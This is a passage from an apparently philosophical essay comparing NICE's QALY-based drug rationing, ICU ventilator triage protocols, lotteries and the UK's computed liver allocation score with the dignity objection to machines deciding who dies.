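English law does not normally allow a health authority to refuse a treatment to everybody without exception. Serjeants' Inn's *Medical Treatment* explains that an authority must be able to envisage an exceptional case. In the leading case, from 2006, Ann Marie Rogers had asked her NHS trust in Swindon for the breast cancer drug Herceptin. The trust funded it only in exceptional circumstances but said cost played no part in its policy. The Court of Appeal could not see what would then distinguish one eligible patient from another, and ruled the policy unlawful.

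A doctor can therefore send the NHS an individual funding request. Under NHS England's *Commissioning policy* (2023), the doctor must usually show that the patient differs clinically from others with the same condition and will benefit more from the treatment because of that difference. The treatment must also be likely to work and be a good use of money. A patient with an extremely severe form of a usually mild disease might qualify, if there is reason to think severity predicts a good response. A patient for whom the standard treatment has failed usually won't, because the policy already takes into account that it fails for some patients. If several patients share the same unusual circumstances, NHS England treats the request as a proposal to change the policy for all of them. Local NHS bodies have their own versions, such as Central East ICB's *Exceptional Cases and Individual Funding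 Requests Policy* (2026), which also requires the patient to be clinically exceptional.

The panels that decide these requests are not allowed to consider a patient's job, family or ambitions, and staff remove such details from an application or send it back. Panels also cannot fund a treatment out of compassion. NHS England says that doing so would require them to judge who is worthier of treatment, and would be unfair to people with equally sad stories who cannot get the same care.

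Heyns wanted people to have individualised consideration and a chance of mercy. The NHS offers a narrow form of individualised consideration and rules out mercy, because it regards patients as having equal worth. Anyone who thinks dignity requires the possibility of mercy must either say the NHS is wrong or explain why mercy matters more when someone is about to be killed than when a panel withholds a drug.

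### Harris's charge

In *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), the philosopher John Harris made the best-known moral case against the QALY. He did not object to using it to choose between two treatments for the same patient. If people prefer a shorter, healthier life to a longer one in severe discomfort, the treatment that adds more QALYs is better for them. But he denied that this preference shows anything about which of two people should live.

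Harris imagined seven patients who will all die without treatment. Treatment would give six of them one more year each and the seventh, George, seven more years, but George's operation costs five times as much as each of the others. The money for George could instead treat five of the other patients and add five years in total, so a health service that maximises QALYs will choose George. Harris argued that such a policy values years of life but gives no value to the lives of the patients who die.

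This resembles Kant's contrast between price and dignity, since the policy allows one person's year to replace another's. Harris himself appealed to equality. He thought the state owes every citizen equal concern and respect, and so may not let some die because their lives would be shorter or less healthy than other people's. He compared medical care to a fair trial, which nobody denies a defendant just because it would be expensive.

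The disability-rights version of the complaint starts from what Harris called double jeopardy. Treating an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia may yield fewer QALYs than treating a patient who would live five healthy years and then die. After the accident disables her, she also loses treatment because of the disability. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, adds that the weights reflect the preferences of the general public, while patients in poor health usually think their lives well worth living. The public rates some states as worse than death. A drug that keeps someone alive for five years in a state weighted at minus 0.2 counts as a loss of one QALY, so it would count as harmful even if it were free.

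The choice of weights also affects which drugs look worthwhile. NICE changed how it values quality of life in 2026. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Lamb (2026) warns on behalf of the drug industry's trade association that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve life without prolonging it.

### The patients nobody sees

Alan Williams, an economist who helped develop the QALY, replied to Harris that an improvement in health has the same value whoever receives it, and that the health service should provide it unless doing so prevents a greater improvement for someone else. The dispute resumed when NICE proposed that the NHS stop paying for certain Alzheimer's drugs. In *It's not NICE to discriminate* (2005), Harris accused NICE of saying that people were not worth treating. Michael Rawlins and Andrew Dillon, who ran NICE, answered in *NICE discrimination*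 (2005) that every health system has finite resources.

On this reply, the price applies to the treatment and does not measure the patient's worth. NICE refuses a drug because the same money would do more good elsewhere. At £25,000 per QALY, the £20,000 in the example would buy other NHS patients 0.8 QALYs. The drug adds 0.5, so paying for it loses 0.3 overall. By applying severity weights, NICE knowingly accepts some losses of this kind to help people who are very ill.

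Claxton and Culyer (2007), in *Rights, responsibilities and NICE*, concede that nobody can know exactly which patients lose out when the NHS buys a new drug. But they insist that these patients are real and that their losses matter as much as those of a patient everyone can see. Harris thought it unethical to choose between two people who both want to live. Claxton and Culyer respond that if nobody chooses, someone will still go without treatment, and an opaque and possibly arbitrary process will determine who.

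This is a good answer to the claim that any limit on spending insults the patient. Harris wanted governments to draw on the whole national budget, including defence, before letting anyone die for lack of money. But that larger budget is also limited, and he admitted he had no satisfactory principle for dividing it.

Claxton and Culyer describe a panel of citizens whom NICE asked about the "rule of rescue", the idea that we must save people in immediate danger whatever it costs. All rejected a strict rule, but most wanted to allow for it in exceptional circumstances. NICE says it cannot apply the rule at all, but *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* (Charlton, 2021) finds that NICE's generosity towards very rare diseases is in line with the rule.

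### Where this reply runs out

A limited budget means that somebody must go without, but that does not make QALYs the right way to decide who. Quigley (2007), in *A NICE Fallacy*, points out that doctors choosing between two treatments for one patient are plainly evaluating treatments. The dispute is about choices between patients. If a treatment scores badly because the woman who needs it has paraplegia, it is little comfort to her that NICE has evaluated only the treatment.

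A health service could work within a limited budget and still count every added year equally. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drug prices, publishes a measure that does this alongside the QALY. Under that measure, two extra years for someone whose quality of life is rated 0.5 count as much as two extra years for someone in full health, instead of half as much.

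Chappell, in *Against “Saving Lives”*, defends the QALY by arguing that medicine, strictly speaking, extends lives rather than saving them, and that some extensions are worth more than others. This seems right about George, who would gain seven years while each of the others would gain one. The argument is less convincing when the supposed size of the gain depends on what healthy people think of living with a disability.

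The ex ante justification has the same gap here. Before people know which illnesses they will get, most have reason to want the budget to buy as much health as possible. Someone born with a serious disability was never in that position. Like the family that lives beside the freeway and has no car, she bears more of the policy's burden than other people and gets less of its benefit.

The reply also depends on the threshold reflecting what the money would achieve elsewhere. In 2015 Claxton and other economists estimated that the NHS gained one extra QALY for every £13,000 or so it spent. If that is right, the £20,000 drug deprives other patients of about 1.5 QALYs, and even a drug at £25,000 per QALY does more harm than good. The 2026 increase had a different purpose, which NICE described as supporting the life sciences sector and the wider economy. The British government had agreed to the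 increase in a trade deal with the United States.

NICE expects the change to let it approve three to five more medicines a year. The industry's trade association estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Nobody has published an estimate of how many patients will lose other care. Those patients have a new grievance, because the NHS now gives up more of their health to buy expensive drugs for other people. The change gives no new grievance to a patient whose drug costs £40,000 per QALY, since that money would still do more good elsewhere.

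### The United States and Germany

American objections to the QALY have mostly been about discrimination. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to use a ranked list of treatments to ration Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The ranking drew on a survey about how bad it would be to live with various symptoms and disabilities, and the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, said that using it would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the quality-of-life ratings and won approval the following year.

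The Affordable Care Act of 2010 then barred Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers older people, from using a price per QALY as a threshold for what it covers. The ban extends to any similar measure that discounts the value of a life because of disability. In 2019 the National Council on Disability, a federal agency, called for a wider ban, arguing that QALYs devalue disabled people's lives.

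In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that goes further in one respect, because it covers anyone who receives the Department's money, including state Medicaid programmes and most hospitals. Recipients may not deny or limit care using a measure that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability. The rule does not name the QALY or forbid every use of it, and researchers may still calculate QALYs. The rule took effect that July. Texas and sixteen other states sued in September 2024, mainly over other parts of it. In December 2025 the Department proposed to narrow the rule's definition of disability but keep the ban on discounting life extension.

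Germany avoids a single threshold in a different way. A committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers judges how much benefit a new drug adds compared with existing treatment for the same disease. The insurers then negotiate a price with the manufacturer, and an arbitration board sets one if they cannot agree. In 2009, Germany's health technology institute, IQWiG, designed a method for weighing costs against benefits that compared treatments only within the same area of medicine. It reasoned that its legal task was to judge whether a price was appropriate, not to set priorities across the whole health system.

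Dignity appears more openly in the German debate than in the American one. The German Ethics Council argued in 2011 that human dignity and basic rights guarantee everyone appropriate care, and that officials may not override an individual's rights for a greater collective benefit. The courts have used narrower grounds. In 2005 the Federal Constitutional Court heard the case of a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease with no standard cure. It ruled that public insurers could not refuse to fund an unconventional treatment for him if the treatment offered some real prospect of helping. The Court relied on the right to life, and on general freedom of action together with the duties of a welfare state.

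Neither country has shown that a health system can do without rationing. American insurers refuse some treatments and some patients cannot afford their share of the bill, while German insurers bargain over price and can lose a drug if the manufacturer withdraws it. Both countries have, however, rejected a common scale on which a disabled person's extra year can count for less than someone else's, or on which one disease is weighed against another. That rejection supports an objection to particular ways of measuring people, and a human committee can use those measures as easily as a machine can.

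### A price for groups and a panel for exceptions

Anyone who accepts NICE's practice agrees that officials may put a price on a gain in health, describe patients by their disease and expected response, and refuse a drug that would have let some of them live longer. They cannot then object to a machine merely because it calculates or sorts people into categories. But agreeing to this when officials set policy does not commit them to accepting a system that assesses each patient separately and decides who gets the drug.

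It is uncertain how much the public's acceptance of NICE proves. *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy* suggests that people tolerate its decisions partly because they know little about how it makes them, and partly because the decisions are usually favourable. NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates. But patients have fought health authorities in court, companies and charities appeal against NICE's decisions, and philosophers have argued about the QALY for forty years. Critics of the dignity objection cite few other practices that have been challenged so much by the people they burden.

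The route for exceptions helps defenders of the dignity objection, because English judges regard a rule with no exceptions as unlawful even when it is otherwise reasonable. But the requirement is modest, since the panel reads a doctor's application, considers only clinical facts and refuses most people whose circumstances are merely unlucky. A hospital that used a machine to allocate drugs could meet it by letting a human panel review the machine's refusals. This would not work for an autonomous weapon, because the target of a strike cannot appeal while still alive, as a patient often can.

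## Intensive care triage when beds run out

A hospital with one free ventilator and two patients who cannot breathe on their own has to choose between people whose names, ages and test results the staff know. The patient who goes without will probably die. Triage rules therefore rank identified people, unlike speed limits and drug budgets. When NICE refuses a drug, for example, its committee decides about a group of patients it has never met.

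During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals in many countries wrote triage rules in advance. But Knochel, Schmolke and colleagues (2023), in *Translating theories of justice into a practice model for triage*, describe how patients filled the hospitals around Bergamo in northern Italy before any agreed guidelines existed, and doctors fell back on contested criteria such as age.

### From a score to a ventilator

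Many protocols start from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score for how badly a patient's organs are failing. Doctors give 0 to 4 points for each of six systems, including the lungs, kidneys and circulation, so the worst possible score is 24. The AAMC, an association of American medical schools, described a pilot in Colorado in which triage teams received a daily SOFA score for every inpatient.

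New York State's 2015 guidelines use the score to sort patients into three priority classes, as summarised in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021). Patients who score above 11 normally get no ventilator, because few would survive even with one. Staff reassess everyone on a ventilator after 48 and 120 hours. A patient in the middle priority class keeps the ventilator unless someone in the top class needs it.

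The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) excludes nobody whom doctors would normally admit to intensive care, because its designers thought that excluding whole categories of patients would make many people feel their lives were "not worth saving". It also drops SOFA. Studies had found that the score predicted deaths from COVID-19 poorly and overestimated Black patients' risk of dying, so they would have lost ventilators to white patients with the same chance of survival. The framework instead suggests LAPS2, a newer score whose weights researchers fitted to hospital records, so a learned model can already help to rank patients within a written rule.

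A hospital may use the framework only when it can neither add enough capacity nor transfer patients elsewhere. A triage officer, a doctor other than the one treating the patient, then gives each patient a priority score, ideally within 90 minutes. Patients with lower scores come first. Suppose Ruth, a 58-year-old bus driver, and Martin, a 41-year-old accountant, both need the last ventilator.

| What counts | Points | Ruth | Martin |
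|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying in hospital | 1 (under 25%) to 4 (over 75%) | 3 (60% risk) | 2 (30% risk) |
| Likely to die within a year from another illness | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Essential worker in a high-risk job | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Home in a very disadvantaged area | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 2 |

Ruth gets the ventilator, although Martin is more likely to survive with it. She gains one point because society owes something to people who take on extra risk for it. An earlier version of the rule, by the doctors White and Lo, gave this priority to people such as health workers and first responders, and the 2021 version extends it to shop staff, farm workers and bus drivers. Her other point corrects for poverty. People from poor areas tend to arrive sicker, partly because they have had worse housing and medical care, so a rule based only on survival would penalize them again for those disadvantages.

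Hospitals may also sort patients into three colour bands, with scores of 1 to 3 in the red, highest-priority band. Ruth and Martin would then both be in the red band. If the hospital treats everyone in a band as tied, the younger patient gets the ventilator when the age difference is significant. That would be Martin, unless the hospital considers 17 years too small a difference and draws lots. The University of Pittsburgh calls both ways of grouping patients reasonable. Ruth lives under one but may lose the ventilator to Martin under the other, so the method that hospital managers chose months earlier can determine which of them lives.

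Whoever gets the ventilator has it for a trial period. If Ruth has a massive stroke and other patients are waiting, the triage team can take her off it. Her family can appeal to an independent committee, but they can't argue that the framework itself is unfair. Martin's family has a weaker right of appeal against the first decision, because they can only argue that the team added up the points wrongly or misapplied a tie-breaker.

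### What the officer may not consider

The framework conflicts with most versions of the dignity objection. It turns patients into numbers, and it forbids the triage officer to use "principles or beliefs that are not included in this document". The officer is not allowed to spare Martin because he has three small children or because he begged. A human applies the rule and knows what death is, but that knowledge is not supposed to affect the result.

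Doctors still have some room for judgment in deciding whether a patient is likely to die within a year. The framework gives no list of diseases that would settle the question, because its designers feared that staff would apply a list to everyone with a given diagnosis. They also left out quality of life and long-term life expectancy, so a patient with three years left ranks equally with one who has thirty. Doctors consider each patient individually, but only to apply the rule's criteria.

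The consistency argument is stronger for triage than for speed limits. If triage is permissible, officials may sometimes rank identified people by a formula, without mercy, knowing that the person ranked last will probably die. Defenders of the dignity objection can still point out that the illness kills the patient, and that one of the two patients would die whatever the hospital did. Neither is true when a weapon selects someone to kill.

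### Two Kantian tests

In *Kantian Dignity and the Allocation of Scarce, Life-Saving Resources* (2024), Kerstein tests the Pittsburgh framework against two accounts of dignity. On the first, which he calls orthodox, every person has incomparable worth, so no person is worth more than another and five people are not worth more than one. On the second, his own, a person has "preeminent" worth, meaning that no amount of anything else could be worth as much. This account allows comparisons between people, so it need not be disrespectful to save twenty people instead of one on the ground that twenty are worth more.

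Edward and Fran are both 70 and have the same poor chance of leaving hospital alive. If they survive, Edward will probably live another ten years, but Fran will die of a brain tumour within one. The Pittsburgh framework gives Edward 4 points and Fran 8, so he gets the ventilator. On the orthodox account, this is wrong because it treats Fran as worth less, and a lottery would presumably be required. On Kerstein's own account, either course is permissible. He thinks one way to respect something of special worth is to keep it in existence for longer, just as a museum might choose to save a painting it could preserve for decades over one it could preserve for only a few years.

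The accounts conflict more sharply with the framework in the case of Abby and Bethany, who are both seven and equally likely to survive their illness. Abby can expect to live to 80 and Bethany, who has a chronic disease, to 60. Bethany comes from a very disadvantaged area, so the framework gives her 0 points to Abby's 1, and Bethany gets the ventilator. The orthodox account again requires a lottery. Kerstein's account allows either a lottery or saving Abby, but choosing Bethany without a lottery is disrespectful on his account, because Abby did nothing to cause Bethany's disadvantage and correcting for it denies Abby any chance of survival.

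His last case is awkward for both accounts. Danny furthered a land deal by blocking health clinics from opening in Cindy's neighbourhood, which delayed treatment for her diabetes. Both are now 60, and treatment would give her ten more years and him twenty. Kerstein's account permits doctors to save Danny and treats saving Cindy outright as a failure of respect, though not necessarily as wrong all things considered. The orthodox account has a different problem, because it would make it wrong to save 50,000 people straight away if the alternative was to save five others.

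On both accounts, the problem with the framework is some of its reasons for preferring one patient over another, not its use of points or the fact that nobody hears the patient's case. A doctor who acted on the same reasons without a formula would fail the same tests. Kerstein also argues that refusing someone a ventilator in these cases does not use that person as a means at all. He does not offer his account as a complete theory of respect, so it leaves open whether a machine could wrong a patient in some other way, but it does not support the idea that ranking patients by formula is wrong in itself.

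### Germany's two rulings

Germany's constitution declares human dignity inviolable, and its courts relied on that principle to strike down a law that allowed hijacked aircraft to be shot down. When the pandemic began in 2020, Germany had no law on triage. Doctors relied on guidelines from their professional associations, which told them to assess every patient individually and give priority to those most likely to survive.

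Nine people, most of them with severe disabilities, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that this left them unprotected. They feared that doctors would mistake a disability for a sign of poor prospects. The court agreed in its order of 16 December 2021, *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations*. It held that the legislature, by doing nothing, had broken the constitution's ban on disadvantaging disabled people and had to act as soon as possible.

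The judges did not object to ranking patients by their chance of surviving the present illness. In their view, this criterion concerns what treatment can achieve and does not judge the worth of a life. They distinguished it from ranking by long-term life expectancy, which would regularly disadvantage disabled people and aim for the longest possible lifespans. Kerstein's account, however, permits doctors to prefer Abby to Bethany because Abby is expected to live longer, so people who appeal to dignity can reach opposite conclusions about the same criterion.

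The Federal Constitutional Court also accepted scoring scales, which it thought could speed up urgent decisions and help doctors treat patients equally. It criticised the frailty scale in the German guidelines because it was designed for other purposes and might score people as frail merely for needing daily help. The judges wrote that dignity forbids weighing life against life but does not stop the legislature from setting criteria for scarce treatment. They were worried partly because existing practice gave doctors too much discretion. Germany's medical association had told them that these decisions could involve "subjective elements" that risked discrimination.

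Parliament responded in December 2022 with a new section 5c of the Protection against Infection Act. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany*, doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, not age, frailty or disability as such. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. The law applied only to shortages that an infectious disease had at least partly caused.

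The German law also banned doctors from taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another. Suppose a man already on a ventilator has a 10% chance of survival and a woman who has just arrived would have an 80% chance with one. She might get his ventilator under New York's approach, but under the German law he would keep it for as long as treatment was medically justified, and she would probably die if no other became free. Knochel and colleagues thought the ban would probably lead to more deaths than other approaches.

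A supporter of the ban can reply that removing a ventilator is something doctors do to a patient, whereas withholding one lets the illness run its course. Many ethicists see no moral difference between the two, though doctors may find removal more distressing. Either way, the distinction limits doctors as much as machines.

Doctors challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court annulled it in a decision dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), which gives the decision's formal wording in the official law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, names one violated right, the freedom to practise an occupation. A law that tells doctors how to treat patients interferes with that freedom, and only a valid law can justify the interference. This one was invalid because the constitution gives the power to regulate triage to Germany's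 sixteen states, not the federal parliament. Two of the eight judges dissented.

The Court did not decide whether the survival criterion, the ban on withdrawal or the two-doctor rule was acceptable in substance. It rejected the doctors' claim about freedom of conscience because they had not pointed to specific treatment decisions. Neither side in the dignity debate can therefore cite the annulment as support. The two-doctor rule also does not show that dignity requires human deciders, because the 2021 order mentioned joint decisions only as one possible safeguard against discrimination.

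The states must now provide the protection that the 2021 order demanded. Verfassungsblog's *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025) criticised the Court for ordering "the legislator" to act and then ruling, four years later, that the wrong parliament had acted. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for disabled people urged the states to agree on uniform rules at once. The Senat von Berlin, the city-state's government, accepts that the states should develop such rules together. In 2026 the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, still saw an urgent need for action and stressed that the Court had not found the ban on withdrawal unlawful in substance. Until a state legislates, its doctors must again rely largely on general bans on discrimination and their own professional guidelines.

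### What a badly chosen rule costs

A fixed rule can protect patients from a doctor's prejudices and still choose the wrong patients. Grand-Clément and colleagues tested New York's guidelines on the records of 807 COVID-19 patients who needed ventilators at three hospitals in the Bronx between March and May 2020. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, even at the peak, when these patients were using 253. Every patient therefore got one, and 543 died. The records show who survived with a ventilator, including people the guidelines would have refused.

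The researchers simulated a shortage by drawing repeated samples from the records, setting the number of ventilators at 180, and assuming that 99% of patients who lost or never received a ventilator because of a rule would die. They compared New York's guidelines with first-come, first-served and with a new rule they derived from the hospital data. The new rule also used only SOFA. Under it, patients who scored 11 or more at the start did not get a ventilator, and those who scored 10 or more later lost theirs.

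| Rule | Average deaths | Deaths above 543 |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585 | 42 |
| New York's guidelines | 583 | 40 |
| New rule using SOFA | 574 | 31 |

New York's guidelines saved only two or three more people than serving patients in order of arrival. The new rule saved about nine more than the guidelines, or over a fifth of the deaths the shortage caused under those guidelines. It was less aggressive about removing patients. The New York guidelines could remove patients with a SOFA score above 7 if they were not improving after 48 or 120 hours, but many such patients with COVID-19 needed more time.

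The first stage of New York's guidelines did worse than choosing patients at random. More than 40% of the patients it would have refused a ventilator would have survived with one, compared with 33% of all the patients. The later assessments were better at identifying patients who would die even with a ventilator. This counts against the German ban on withdrawal, since doctors know most about a patient's chances after treatment has begun.

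These figures come from one hospital system early in the pandemic, and the researchers derived and tested the new rule on the same patients, which probably overstates its benefit. The difference between New York's guidelines and order of arrival still matters morally, because taking a ventilator from someone who is using it needs a stronger justification than saving two or three people out of 807. Grand-Clément and colleagues also doubt that guidelines could justify this if they do no better than order of arrival.

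Adding age to the new rule made it perform worse, because it refused more patients, and adding other illnesses did not clearly improve it. A more complex procedure, which the researchers did not restrict to a form that doctors could read, cut deaths further, to about 569. Choosing the readable rule instead would mean five or six more deaths. Someone who thinks patients are entitled to know why they lost a ventilator might accept those deaths, but their number grows with the size of the emergency.

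The study also shows that the public has accepted triage with little experience of it. *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?*, published by UPMC, the hospital group linked to the university, reported that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the Pittsburgh framework or were doing so. But when Grand-Clément and colleagues wrote, nobody had put the American states' guidelines into practice. People had accepted a plan, but few families had lost someone because of it. That makes triage by score weaker evidence in the consistency argument than NICE's decisions, which patients have contested for decades.

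### Drawing lots

A lottery is the simplest mechanical rule. It involves no weighing of reasons, no hearing and no mercy, yet many people think it is the fairest way to choose between patients with equal claims. The Pittsburgh framework uses one as its last tie-breaker for that reason. On the orthodox Kantian account, dignity requires a lottery far more often.

The philosopher John Taurek went further in his 1977 essay *Should the Numbers Count?* He imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin, to give each of the six an even chance. He thought no one suffers the loss of five lives, because each person can lose only their own, and the one stands to lose as much as any of the five.

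Derek Parfit replied that each death is a loss and more deaths are a greater loss, even if no single person suffers the combined loss. T. M. Scanlon, building on work by Frances Kamm, gave an argument that does not add up losses. If one person stood on each side, their claims would balance. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, that person's presence has made no difference, and they can complain that the rescuer ignored them. Other philosophers prefer a weighted lottery, which would give the group of five a five-in-six chance.

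Lotteries also save fewer lives than choosing the patient with the better prospects. Suppose Ruth and Martin would both die without the ventilator. Giving it to Martin saves 0.7 lives on average and giving it to Ruth saves 0.4, so a coin toss saves 0.55. Taurek's followers have to say that an equal chance for Ruth is worth that loss. Most triage protocols use a lottery only when other criteria do not separate the patients, which keeps the loss small.

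This is a problem for anyone who says dignity requires a decider who understands the value of a life. If a hospital may let a coin, which understands nothing, decide between Ruth and Martin, then not every choice of who lives needs a judging mind when it is made.

Defenders can reply that people choose the lottery because of what it expresses. By drawing lots, the staff acknowledge that neither patient has a stronger claim, and the loser has no reason to feel judged as worth less. This explains well why lotteries seem respectful, but it relies on people understanding what they are choosing when they set the policy. Engineers and officials who adopt an accurate machine because it protects everyone better can also say that their choice expresses respect.

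The defender might answer that a machine ranks people and a lottery does not. A learned model that nobody can predict cannot replace a lottery here, because patients with certain characteristics might lose every time. But the triage officer in Pittsburgh also ranks people, so if ranking is wrong, replacing the machine with a doctor does not remove the wrong.

Lotteries give the critics less support when nobody has to die. An army that drew lots to decide which of its prisoners to shoot would wrong all of them, even though each had an equal chance. Drawing lots for a ventilator is fair because both patients need it and only one can have it. A person targeted by a weapon is not competing with anyone for a scarce means of survival, so the fairness of a hospital lottery cannot show that a mindless procedure may choose whom to kill.

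## Organ allocation by a computed score

A donated liver, like the last free ventilator, can usually save only one of the patients who need it. For about half of the livers donated in the United Kingdom, a statistical model determines who gets the first offer. A computer scores each patient from their latest test results and ranks them by name, without any person comparing them. The hospital treating the patient at the top of the list then has 45 minutes to reply. This is the closest medical practice to a machine deciding who lives that critics of the dignity objection can cite.

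NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the previous system in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Livers went to transplant centres by region, and doctors at each centre gave them to the patients they thought needed them most. Two equally ill people could therefore have different chances of getting a liver at different hospitals.

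The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals the designers could have chosen. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first, though they may not live long after the transplant. Ranking by utility favours the patients expected to live longest with the new liver, but more of the sickest die waiting. The designers chose the third goal, transplant benefit, which combines the two by measuring how much longer a patient is expected to live with a transplant than without one. The highest scores go to patients who would die soon without a transplant and do well with one.

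### How the score works

The Transplant Benefit Score uses 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor, all listed in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The patient's facts include age, type of liver disease, several blood tests and, for liver cancer, the size and number of the tumours. The donor's include age, diabetes and cause of death, so a patient's score changes from one donor's liver to the next.

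Two statistical models turn these facts into predictions. One estimates how long the patient would live without a transplant, and the other how long the patient would live with this particular liver. Allen and colleagues fitted both to the national transplant registry, then simulated who would have received livers in a separate group of patients whose records the models had not seen. Both predictions count only the next five years, or 1,826 days. The score is the difference:

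score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Suppose Alan, who is 62, and Sophie, who is 34, are both waiting when a suitable liver becomes available.

| | Alan | Sophie |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days with this liver | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Expected days without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Score | 1,336 | 712 |

Alan gets the offer. The computer calculates scores to five decimal places, and if two patients still tie, the one with the lower registration number comes first.

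Some patients bypass the score. People whose livers have suddenly failed come before everyone else, in order of waiting time. Patients with certain rarer conditions, such as those the two survival predictions would not capture well, have a separate list, also ordered by waiting time. Each time a liver reaches the non-urgent patients, the computer chooses at random between the scored list and the separate one, with a 10% chance of picking the separate list.

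### What a surgeon can refuse

The surgeon treating Alan decides whether to accept the liver for him, and may refuse it because of its condition or Alan's. Surgeons often refuse livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counted 9,915 offers to named patients between March 2018 and September 2025, excluding the first months of the pandemic. Patients who received any offers typically received two, and one patient received 34. Of these offers, 6,788 were of livers that someone eventually received, so a refusal often meant only that the liver did not suit that patient.

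If a surgeon declines the liver for Alan, it goes to the next person in the national ranking, and the surgeon cannot give it to someone else on the hospital's own list. NHS Blood and Transplant suspended this restriction between March and July 2020 and let hospitals use a liver for any urgent patient.

Human judgment therefore protects the patient at the top of the list from a bad liver, but it does nothing for Sophie. Alan's surgeon has no reason to think about her, and her own surgeon gets no say unless everyone above her declines. An operator who can call off a weapon's strike protects the person the machine has selected to die, but in the liver scheme the person who stands to lose is the one the machine has passed over, and no human looks at her case before the liver goes to Alan.

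Doctors have more freedom with the other half of donated livers, which come from people declared dead after their hearts stopped. These livers are more likely to fail, and they go first to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. Some doctors have used them for patients who wait a long time under the national score.

### Five years and the young

Sophie's and Alan's figures are the medians for two age groups, 25 to 49 and 60 or over. Researchers obtained them by modelling the scores of 1,808 patients whom Edinburgh's transplant unit had assessed since 2002. The two groups were equally ill by the usual measures of liver disease, but the older group's median score was almost twice as high.

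Alan leads Sophie by 624 points, and 598 of those points come from the model's estimate that he would die much sooner than she would without a transplant. Their predicted survival with a transplant is almost the same, because the prediction stops at five years and most recipients in both age groups live that long. If Sophie would live another forty years with the liver and Alan another twelve, that difference does not affect the score.

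A longer horizon could reverse the order. Suppose the score counted twenty years, and that on average Alan would live 11 of them with the liver and 1 without it, while Sophie would live 18 with it and 3 without. Alan would gain 10 years and Sophie 15. These figures are invented, and nobody can predict twenty-year survival very reliably, which is one reason for stopping at five years. But "the most benefit from this liver" means something different over five years than over twenty, and most patients would not guess which horizon the score uses.

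The estimates of survival without a transplant may also be inaccurate. Researchers can follow patients on the list only until they get a liver or leave, so they can't observe how long recipients would have lived without a transplant. If doctors chose recipients partly for reasons missing from the records, the model's estimates of the effects of age or disease can include the effects of those choices.

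An older patient whose disease was too mild to meet the usual minimum for joining the waiting list could still score high enough to make an organ offer likely. Many younger patients had to become extremely ill before they scored that high. The main American and continental European schemes did not prioritise patients by age.

The evidence partly supports the score. Older patients had been more likely to die on the list, but after 2018 death rates became similar across age groups. Deaths soon after joining the list also fell. The longer record is less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining, and the figure has since ranged from 6% to 12%. The algorithm also did not create the whole problem for young people, who had always waited longer, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias*.

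The early score also put some patients with liver cancer at a disadvantage. It could predict that someone with a tumour would live longer without a transplant than a similar patient who had none, which lowered the cancer patient's place on the list. But in American records that researchers corrected for bias, cancer patients had shorter average survival at every level of liver disease. A probable explanation is that people with tumours tend to join the list while their livers still work fairly well, so a model fitted to data from the list can link the tumour itself to longer survival.

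### How the problem came to light

Five years after the launch, Attia, Rowe and colleagues argued in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (*The Lancet*, 2023) that doctors and patients should be able to understand the basis for a decision. Press reports about young people on the waiting list followed that year, and the Edinburgh results came out in 2024.

NHS Blood and Transplant had by then recalculated the weights, in October 2022. In May 2023, after its monitoring committee discussed the matter, it had also set the weight for being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer. Age still affected the score.

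A full review followed in 2025. According to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), charities asked for outside experts to check the algorithm and for it to be published in a form patients could follow. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. The draft review recommended a simpler score based on need that would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a way for patients to appeal their priority and a tool for calculating scores. In *NLOS*, its response to the draft, PSC Support welcomed these proposals but complained that the scheme had gone more than five years without making earlier changes that its own advisers had agreed.

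The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe, one of the doctors behind the *Lancet* letter, would lead its implementation with Lisa Mumford. At the start of 2026 a replacement was being prepared, but the policy in force still listed age among the inputs.

### American lungs

The United States has ranked patients for lung transplants by a computed score since 2005. The first version also subtracted expected survival without a transplant from expected survival with one, but over one year instead of five. It counted survival without a transplant twice so that urgent patients would rank higher.

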